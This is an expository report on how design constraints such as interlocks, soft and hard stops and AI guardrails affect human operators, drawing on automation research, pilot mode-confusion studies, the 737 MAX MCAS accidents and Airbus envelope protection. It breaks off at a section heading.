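# Over-Constraining Operators in Automated and AI-Enabled Systems

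## What it means to constrain an operator

A microwave oven heats food only while its door is shut. Opening the door trips switches in the latch that cut the power, and the oven stays off until someone closes the door and starts it again. Engineers call this an interlock, a mechanism that makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. It protects people even when they are tired, because they don't have to remember to turn the oven off before opening the door.

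In this report, a constraint is any design feature or rule, such as an interlock, that removes, blocks or slows an action the operator could otherwise take. The operator is the person who runs or supervises a system at the moment of use, such as a pilot, nurse, driver, caseworker or security analyst. Designers add constraints to prevent operators' mistakes. Constraints often do prevent them, but sometimes they shift the mistakes to another person or a worse moment, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

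### Kinds of constraint

The microwave door blocks an action outright. Software that asks "are you sure?" before it erases a folder demands confirmation. A written checklist prescribes a procedure. Every control still works, but the operator has to use the controls in a set order. A designer can also hide a function by leaving it off the screen or putting it behind a supervisor's login. Menus do this every day, as the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) point out in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. A person using a menu can answer only with inputs on the designer's list, and so has to behave rather like a machine with a fixed set of states. The machine can also take over the whole task, as an autopilot does, and leave the operator to watch.

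Any of these constraints can be more or less firm. A hard stop is one the operator cannot pass from their station, or can pass only with someone else's help. The operator can pass a soft stop with extra effort, such as a harder push on a lever, a typed reason or a second click. Passing a soft stop or rejecting a machine's decision is an override. The line between hard and soft is partly social. A checklist cannot physically stop anyone, but it becomes a much harder constraint when an employer dismisses people for departing from it.

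A childproof cap on a pill bottle shows how a constraint can go wrong. If the cap keeps an arthritic patient from her own medicine, that is a false block, in which a constraint stops a correct action. If she then leaves the cap off for good, that is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the job done that avoids the constraint. If a visiting grandchild finds the open bottle and comes to harm, that is a displaced error, which a constraint prevents in one place and causes or permits in another.

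In AI products, a constraint is usually called a guardrail, meaning a trained refusal, a filter or a permission check that limits what a user, or an AI agent acting for one, can do. Some specialists instead use the word for duties on the AI and its developers. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, uses it this way. Its guardrails include alerts when a person has to step in and controls that let the operator override the system. The Society, the main professional body for the study of people at work with machines, also holds that forty years of research shows that such systems often introduce new kinds of error, because people have to make up for whatever the system cannot do.

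### Why a barrier beats an instruction

The case for constraint starts from the observation that competent, well-meaning people keep making slips, and that telling them to take care does little to change the rate. Someone who slips once in a thousand attempts, and who performs the action ten thousand times in a career, should expect about ten slips. An instruction helps only if the operator recalls it at the right moment, and the fatigue or hurry that causes the slip also makes the instruction harder to recall. A physical barrier works regardless of the operator's state of mind. The example assumes a steady slip rate, but sleep, training and the layout of the controls all shift it, and a designer who can fix the layout may not need the barrier.

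Bainbridge (1983), the best-known critic of automation, offers some support for this case. In *Ironies of Automation*, she considered failures that develop within seconds and without warning, as they can in a pressurised-water reactor. Because no person can respond in time, she concluded that these failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also thought shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap.

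Bainbridge also thought that, unless a task requires a fixed sequence, it is better for the barrier to check the effects of what the operator does than the individual actions. Checking actions allows only one way of doing the job and stops an operator who has found another good way, while a barrier that checks effects steps in only when the result is likely to be bad.

Experimental evidence also supports handing over the whole task. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. compared levels of automation in a complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Balfe et al. thought a middle level might bring much of the benefit at a lower cost.

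### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the process industries, in which automatic control does a plant's routine work and a person steps in when something goes wrong. In her paper *Ironies of Automation*, she used "irony" for a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute of the same name, places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for systems without operators.

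Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove them. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this because, she wrote, those who had collected the data were reluctant to publish numbers that were difficult to interpret. This first step is therefore the least documented part of the argument, although it is hard to see how it could be false.

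Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones nobody could work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of jobs, with little thought given to supporting them. The two most important are monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The fine sense of timing goes first, so a veteran who has spent years watching a machine may handle the controls like a novice. This loss is called deskilling, and researchers have measured it in airline pilots. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by acting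 on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing. "Ironies of Automation" notes that manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and can act only on minimal information.

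Watching is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that if the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

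An operator has to take over when something is already wrong with the process, and so must take unusual actions and have more skill than average. The automatic control may also have hidden the trouble by compensating for it until it could no longer be controlled. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. Her remedies were modest: a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, and automatic systems that fail obviously.

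Strauch, a retired investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, matched the argument to accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When alarms warned that the ship was turning too sharply, they raised the turning limit to silence them, and soon afterwards they handed over the watch. The second mate, who didn't know about the settings, saw the ship swinging, switched to manual steering and made the swings larger, until the ship heeled by 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. Bainbridge had written that an operator taking over unprepared might set the process into oscillation, which is nearly what happened here. Strauch picked his accidents to illustrate the ironies, so they show that the failure happens but not how often automation prevented a worse one.

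Mica Endsley generalized the pattern in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) as the automation conundrum. She argued that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less aware its human overseers will be and the less able to take over when they have to. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release about her paper, lists the causes as complacency, excessive trust and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves. Making the machine more reliable therefore reduces the number of failures but leaves the operator less ready for those that remain.

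It is unclear how far this holds outside the laboratory. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier pooling of 18 studies. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They concede that few of the studies used real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator and found no such trade-off. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation.

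The reply from Wickens and his co-authors is fairly damaging. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated support system kept working throughout, so the crews never faced the automation failure that the theory is about. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did rise with automation. Even so, Wickens and his co-authors go no further than calling the effect in real workplaces an open issue. That seems right, because the conundrum has decent laboratory support and a plausible mechanism, but its size among experienced professionals is not known.

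### Beyond automation

Bainbridge was writing about machines that take over a task, and not all of her argument applies to a blocked command or a confirmation box. For example, a driver who cannot shift out of park without pressing the brake loses no skill worth having. Her points about designers' errors and the tasks left to operators do apply, since every constraint reflects someone's guess about which actions will be wrong.

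Hollnagel and Dekker build on that guess, extending Bainbridge's ironies from automation to training, procedures and design. They argue that there is always a gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it, and that operators fill it by adapting. One of their examples, from an earlier study, is a new monitoring system for heart-bypass operations. Before each procedure, technicians had to complete an elaborate set-up of cables, labels and windows to get a display the anaesthetists could use, and the staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A constraint that prevented this improvising would have left the team with the display as designed.

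They also add an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the substitution principle, which holds that a designer can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else. The principle fails whenever the parts of a system depend on one another, as they nearly always do, because the people around the new part change how they work.

Hollnagel and Dekker claim that constraining people through training or design increases the variability of their performance instead of reducing it. The bypass case makes this believable for one badly fitting device, but it doesn't compare constrained with unconstrained work, and the microwave door is a counterexample. They also want managers to keep variability within acceptable limits without relying on "constraints and compliance", but it is unclear what would enforce the limits instead. Bainbridge's discussion of interlocks and automatic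 shutdowns is more useful on this point.

Jens Rasmussen explained why limits give way over time. He pictured a working organisation as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, overloads its workers if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push the work away from economic failure and workers push it away from overload, and both pressures tend to move it toward accidents. He wrote in the caption to his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), that under strong gradients "behaviour will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

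Following a rule or responding to a prompt takes effort, so on this account people always have a reason to let the practice erode, and hospital staff are well known for their workarounds. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* gives an example from cloud computing, where computing power became so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures to get it, sometimes ending up with less dependable systems. Drift is also an argument for hard stops, such as locked doors, because they stay where the designer put them even as safety margins that depend on good habits erode. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which the pressures Rasmussen named produce the drift he described. This shows that the idea is coherent, but it would take field data to show that real workplaces behave this way.

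### When a stop pays

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is the author's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Consider only the actions that a constraint would flag. A share p of them are errors and the rest are correct. An error that goes through does harm H, and a false block does harm D. With no barrier, the expected loss per flagged action is pH. A hard stop prevents all the errors and blocks all the correct actions, so it costs (1−p)D. With a soft stop, operators push through a share e of the wrong actions and a share c of the right ones, and interrupting a right action costs f each time. The loss is then

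p·e·H + (1−p)[(1−c)D + f].

Let p = 0.1, H = 100, e = 0.5, c = 0.9 and f = 0.2. For two values of D, the losses are:

| Harm of a false block | No barrier | Soft stop | Hard stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D = 5 | 10 | 5.63 | 4.5 |
| D = 20 | 10 | 6.98 | 18 |

The hard stop is best when a false block is only a nuisance, but when a false block does real harm, the soft stop is best and the hard stop is worse than no barrier. With the other numbers fixed, the hard stop is best up to a D (the harm from a false block) of about 6.4, the soft stop is best from there to about 54, and no barrier is best above that.

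The soft stop helps only if operators push through right actions more readily than wrong ones. Habituation reduces this difference, because people pay less and less attention to a prompt that they see often and that seldom matters. If e rises to 0.9, so that operators push through wrong actions as readily as right ones, the soft stop's loss at D = 5 rises to 9.63, which is hardly better than having no stop. At D = 20 the loss is 10.98, which is worse than having no stop.

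The model treats a blocked error as gone, so it omits errors that the block displaces to other parts of the system. At D = 5, the hard stop saves 5.5 per flagged action compared with no barrier. If workarounds, lost skill or an automation surprise (the machine doing something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain) cause losses greater than that elsewhere in the system, there is no net saving. A designer who counts only blocked actions would not detect those losses.

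### Rare errors

The value p = 0.1 was also generous, because many constraints guard against things that hardly ever happen. In those cases, false blocks can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100,000 requests reach a filter and 100 of them are harmful. If the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it stops 90 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, or about 55 false blocks for every correct one. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so blocking even a small share of them produces many false blocks.

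Among the requests this filter flags, p is 90 out of 5,085, or just under 0.018. With D = 5 and the other values as before, the model gives a loss of 1.77 with no barrier, 1.57 with a soft stop and 4.91 with a hard stop, which is now by far the worst choice. The hard stop would beat having no barrier only if a harmful request did more than about 55 times the damage of a false block. Some requests easily meet that condition, such as when the harm is a death and rephrasing after a false block takes someone a minute. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks tenfold, to 0.5%, would still leave about 500 legitimate requests blocked along with the same 90 harmful ones. To make the two numbers equal, the filter would have to wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.

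## Pilots surprised by their own automation

Since the 1980s, airline pilots have done much of their flying by giving instructions to a flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and steers the aircraft along it. This has made flying more precise and efficient, but the automation sometimes surprises the crew. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote another researcher's list of the questions pilots most often ask in these cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

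### How a mode changes

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what a given input does. On the Boeing 737-300, the aircraft Sarter and Woods studied, pilots choose modes on a panel of knobs and buttons. They can dial in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and press a button to make the aircraft fly to it. For longer stretches, they type a flight path into a separate keyboard unit, then press a button on the panel for vertical navigation, the mode in which the aircraft climbs and descends along that path. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

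A mode can also change without any action by the crew. Some of these changes are routine, such as the switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches its target. Others prevent a dangerous loss of speed. If a pilot selects a very steep rate of climb, the computer holds that rate while the aircraft slows down, until the speed leaves its permitted range. The system then switches from the pilot's mode to one called level change, which holds the speed and lets the rate of climb vary. The rate of climb can then change sharply, and pilots' reports suggested that the displays made such changes hard to follow.

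One crew told Sarter and Woods about a descent that didn't start, although no equipment had failed. The pilots had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed that the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level, even though the autopilot, automatic throttle and vertical navigation were all engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its maximum speed.

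Pilots could meet the same surprise in vertical navigation. An interlock prevents the aircraft from descending below the altitude set on the panel, whatever the typed flight path requires, so a pilot must dial in a lower altitude before the aircraft can descend. This is a sensible precaution where other traffic may be flying underneath. Pilots who forgot to do this saw the aircraft fly past its descent point and slow down, and some didn't realise that the panel setting had overridden the computer.

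### What the early studies found

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking when the automation had surprised them and which modes they did not understand. The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded and 38 reports about the logic of vertical navigation, including nine of descents that failed to start.

Another 54 reports were about the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that worked in one could fail in another. The message "Invalid Entry" did not show the right format. These were false blocks, since the pilot's intention was correct and only the format was wrong. They often happened when pilots were short of time, and some contributed to aircraft missing their assigned altitudes.

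Six reports were about the approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. During one final descent, a controller suddenly asked the crew to hold their altitude and turn left 90 degrees. The pilots pressed the buttons for holding altitude and selecting a heading, but neither mode would engage once the approach mode had locked on to the runway's radio beams. They eventually switched off all the automation.

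The survey had a 15% reply rate and asked for surprises, so it cannot show how common these surprises were, but it is better evidence of the kinds that occur. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews training for the 737-300, over fifteen simulator sessions. The crews learned the basic operations quickly. By the last sessions, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system affected one another, which had also puzzled the experienced pilots in the survey.

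In the experiment, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor sat in the other seat, and the pilots answered questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less familiar ones.

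The clearest example was an aborted takeoff. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engine levers forward to takeoff power, and if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. Above 64 knots, the display changes to "throttle hold" and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. To abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, a pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle first. When Sarter and Woods asked the 20 pilots how they would do it, 16 left out that step. Three of the 16 realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and two others said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. One of the four who answered correctly thought of the step only as standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

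Pilots also had similar trouble with the approach mode. Only three of the 20 could name all three ways of leaving it after it had locked on, and seven could name none. When the experimenters made the vertical guidance signal fail, the display removed the symbols that depended on it, and some pilots looked straight at the display for several minutes before noticing. This was a design fault, because a blank space is easy to overlook.

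Some of these results reflect pilots' memory more than their flying. The pilots described the aborted takeoff without performing it, and a pilot who felt the levers move forward under their hand might well have coped. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move won't be ready to hold them.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after typing in its new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Most of these slips involved modes that required pilots to enter targets on the keyboard unit and then press a button on the panel, so a different layout might have prevented some of them.

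### Looking at the display without taking it in

Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320 using a simulation of complete flights. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they argued that pilots' poor awareness of modes was "not simply a pilot problem".

An obvious remedy would be to get pilots to look at the mode display more often. A 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked where pilots looked. Its design seems to be the one Mumaw described in a talk, *What's it doing now?* (2000), when he worked on human factors at Boeing. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew an hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, while the experimenters planted false mode indications on the display.

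In one test, the aircraft was cruising in a vertical navigation mode that would hold its altitude and fly past the descent point. The display showed this mode correctly. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 looked at the displayed mode but did nothing about it. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain what the aircraft had done.

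Mumaw and Billman suggest that the nine may have looked at the abbreviation without taking it in, or may have read it and not known what it meant for the descent. The eye-tracking record is consistent with both explanations, but a more noticeable display would help only with the first. The second is a gap in knowledge that, judging by Mumaw's talk, probably came from training. Airlines taught new pilots only the basics of the automation and expected them to learn the rest in service, where nobody was available to teach them and the system gave them too little feedback to work it out.

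### How often it happens, and how much it matters

Experimenters give pilots in simulators more trouble in an hour than they would meet in months of ordinary flying. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about their normal work and estimated that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. That is roughly one in every 110 flights for the typical pilot in the sample, who made 28 flights a month. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

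Few of these surprises did any harm. The aircraft entered a state the crew did not want in about 10% of cases, and one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot has an incident worth reporting once every one to three years.

The causes of these surprises are more disputed. One theory is that pilots become complacent, trusting a reliable machine too much and no longer checking it. A rival theory is that pilots keep fitting what they see to what they expect, and are surprised when the two no longer fit. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker used the same survey to choose between the theories and favoured the second. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the system. Most had noticed the problem themselves, while only 7% learned of it from a warning system and 5% from the other pilot. Pilots could name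 more than one cause, and too much trust accounted for only 38 of the 315 causes they gave.

The evidence for this choice is weaker than it looks. People are poor judges of their own complacency, and a pilot can report only the surprises that somebody noticed. The pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, in 63% of cases. Because aircraft systems rarely fail, De Boer and Dekker infer that the pilots hadn't understood the system. They may be right, but this is their interpretation of answers that literally describe broken equipment.

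None of this research shows that mode confusion has made flying more dangerous. The simulator studies had 20 pilots each and no accidents to count, and none of the work compares accident rates in automated and older aircraft. The automation may have prevented more errors than it caused. Accident investigations don't answer the question either. Mumaw and Billman describe an industry review of 18 accidents and serious incidents in which crews lost track of what the aircraft was doing. In every case, the crew's attention had first moved away from the flight path. But the reviewers chose those events because awareness had failed, and they also found other causes, including tired or otherwise impaired crews and poor warning systems. The research does establish that qualified pilots often can't predict what their automation will do in unusual conditions, so designers should not count on them to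 diagnose its behavior quickly.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing counted on pilots to diagnose problems quickly when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both accidents, software that the pilots had not engaged kept pushing the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) used the preliminary accident findings to examine how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had judged that software safe.

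The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

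The first version was for medium speeds. Boeing extended it to low speeds during development and revised the software in March 2016 to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. Air moving slowly over the tail exerts less force, so the low-speed version had to be able to move the stabilizer much further. After the change, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the same hazard rating.

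MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from either could trigger the software. MCAS then moved the stabilizer nose-down and moved it back once the reading fell. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

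Repeating the nose-down command makes sense when the sensor works, because a reading that stays high means the nose is still too high. When the sensor is stuck on a high value, the reading can't fall, so MCAS keeps activating. The pilot could override it, but the override lasted only five seconds, and each correction led to another nose-down movement.

Pilots naturally pull back on the control column when the nose drops. The column moves the elevators, flaps on the rear edge of the stabilizer. The elevators can balance a small movement of the stabilizer, but once it has moved far enough the pilot has to pull very hard, and eventually pulling isn't enough. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS bypassed that cut-out because Boeing had designed it to work when the pilot was already pulling back. A pilot who relied on the cut-out would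 therefore find that pulling back did not stop MCAS.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers must rate how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines the design protection, procedures and training needed. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four categories, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It based the rating on how it expected pilots to respond. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the movement from the trim wheel turning, the change in flight path or the extra force on the column. It said they could then hold the aircraft level with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement was continuous, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer, a fault whose procedure they had already memorised. That procedure included turning off the electric trim with two cutout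 switches and trimming by hand.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. In that guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to remove any extra force on the controls, so the force would not last for "any significant duration".

Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would have caused the movement, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings it would have set off. They had one clear symptom to deal with and knew they were in a test.

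Boeing left specific training on MCAS out of MAX training because it expected pilots to treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabilizer, according to Flying magazine. Pilots had a procedure for the symptom but no instruction about the software that could cause it. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false sensor reading, including repeated nose-down trim. Pilots were to respond by turning off the electric trim and leaving it off for the rest of the flight.

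### What the crews faced

The fault had also occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, under a different crew, so the NTSB's account covers three such flights.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
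| Crew's response | Trimmed back several times, then turned off the electric trim | Trimmed back more than 20 times | Trimmed back twice, then turned off the electric trim |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed, 189 deaths | Crashed, 157 deaths |

On all three flights, the trouble began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft left the ground or shortly afterwards, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and alerts flagged both disagreements. These warnings suggested faulty instruments, and the Lion Air 610 crew asked a controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. The nose-down movements started only when the flaps came up.

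The movements also didn't look much like a runaway. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to ten seconds at a time and stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches. A crew could reasonably think each time that they had fixed the problem. Lowering the flaps disables MCAS, and the Lion Air 610 crew lowered them for almost two minutes. After they raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered nearly all of these movements but didn't fully counter the last few.

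The Ethiopian crew did find the remedy. They trimmed back twice, discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, turned off the electric trim. But the stabilizer was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the pilots' trim switches briefly moved the stabilizer nose-up twice, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and follow the procedure. This crew largely did both and still lost the aircraft, because by then it was badly out of trim.

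The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that both crews had responded differently from how the manufacturer and the regulator had expected. He also stressed that the NTSB report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

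### The case against the crews and the airlines

Some people put more of the blame on training and maintenance, and their best evidence is the previous Lion Air flight. That crew faced the same false readings, shaking column and nose-down movements. After the nose had been pushed down several times, the captain turned off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off for good and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. So a crew could deal with the problem without special instruction about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew also had guidance that the Lion Air crews lacked, because four months earlier the FAA had told pilots to leave the electric trim off.

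Maintenance also failed, because the aircraft should not have taken off with the same 20-degree error between its sensors that it had on the previous flight. After that earlier flight landed, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a third warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported doesn't include the nose-down trimming.

These points explain why the accidents happened on those particular days, but they do little to justify the certification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately, but even the one crew of the three that landed safely did not. They tried the trim switches several times first, and they worked through three checklists in all. A safety assessment has to hold for the ordinary range of crews and repairs, because airlines will operate the aircraft with all of them. Better training or a better repair might well have prevented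 either accident, but the design left very little margin without them.

### What changed

The weakness in the assumption was already known. A 1996 FAA review of modern cockpits found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of their automation, the aviation journalist David Learmount reported at the time. By his account, the review's main theme was that people do not always react as a system's designers expect, so the system has to tolerate their errors. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. Boeing's assumptions about the MAX still passed certification.

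In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX with all the warnings a failure could produce, to require the same of other manufacturers wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to notify foreign regulators of the problem. It also asked for sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots, for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first when many warnings sound together, and for rules requiring both. The request for test methods is the most fundamental, because without them a manufacturer can simulate more warnings and still only guess how ordinary pilots will respond.

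Boeing also changed the software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of starting again after every correction, and it can't move the stabilizer too far for a pilot to hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Pilots had to train on the system in a simulator before flying the MAX again. An aircraft with a bad sensor now flies without the help MCAS was meant to give, but that help matters only at unusually high angles of attack, while the old software could act on a false reading in ordinary flight.

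## Airliners that limit what the pilot can command

Boeing designed MCAS for a narrow set of flight conditions on one model. Almost thirty years earlier, Airbus had limited nearly everything a pilot could command. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers read the pilot's stick and work out how far to move the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. No cable joins the stick to the tail, so the software can carry out only part of a command. Airbus used this to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact. Engineers call this flight envelope protection.

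### The limits

The full set of limits applies in "normal law", the mode the flight controls use unless several things have failed at once. Most of the figures below come from *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), which gives them for the A330-200. Rogers, an A320 captain at United Airlines, wrote it for a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union.

| What the pilot commands | Limit in normal law |
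| --- | --- |
| Load factor, flaps in | −1 g to +2.5 g |
| Load factor, flaps out | 0 g to +2 g |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down |
| Bank | 67° |
| Speed, with the stick held fully forward | 16 knots above the maximum operating speed |
| Angle of attack | A set maximum, generally a little below the stall |

Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in straight and level flight, and at 2.5 g everyone aboard feels two and a half times as heavy. A level turn needs a load factor of 1/cos(bank angle), which reaches 2.5 at about 66 degrees, so the bank limit is almost exactly the angle at which the load limit would prevent a steeper level turn anyway.

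The angle-of-attack limit works by changing what the stick does. In ordinary flight, pulling back steepens the flight path, and the aircraft holds the new path when the pilot lets go. Once the wing passes a threshold angle, the stick's position sets the angle of attack itself, from the threshold when the stick is centred to the maximum when it is fully back. A pilot who pulls all the way back gets nearly all the lift the wing can produce without stalling or having to judge how hard to pull. Airbus tells pilots to pull fully back and use full thrust when they have to escape from rising ground. If the speed brakes are out, they retract automatically.

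The limits also compensate for the speed stability that Airbus removed. A conventional airliner that slows down tends to drop its nose and regain the speed its pilot trimmed it for. An Airbus holds its flight path and lets the speed drift, which can reduce the pilot's workload but does not meet the certification rule on speed stability. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* that Airbus satisfied the intent of the rule with envelope protection, which restores the missing stability at the edges of the flight envelope. An Airbus that loses its protections may therefore have less natural resistance to a stall than a conventional airliner.

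### Boeing's softer limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777 of 1995, has soft stops, which resist the pilot but can be overpowered. The pilot cannot trim the aircraft to fly below a minimum speed, so flying slower requires holding the column back continuously, and the column becomes even harder to pull near the stall. If the pilot banks too far, the computers push the wheel the other way. A pilot who keeps pulling or turning can still stall the aircraft or roll it past the limit. Pilots can also use a guarded switch on the overhead panel, which Airbus cockpits lack, to shut off the main flight computers and control the surfaces directly.

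The 777 gives pilots less warning about load factor. According to Rogers, the column gets heavier, but there is no warning at 2.5 g. He also suspected that Airbus had little choice but to use hard limits, because its pilots fly with a small side stick. Unpublished research suggested that increasing force is a poor signal on a control that hardly moves.

### The dispute

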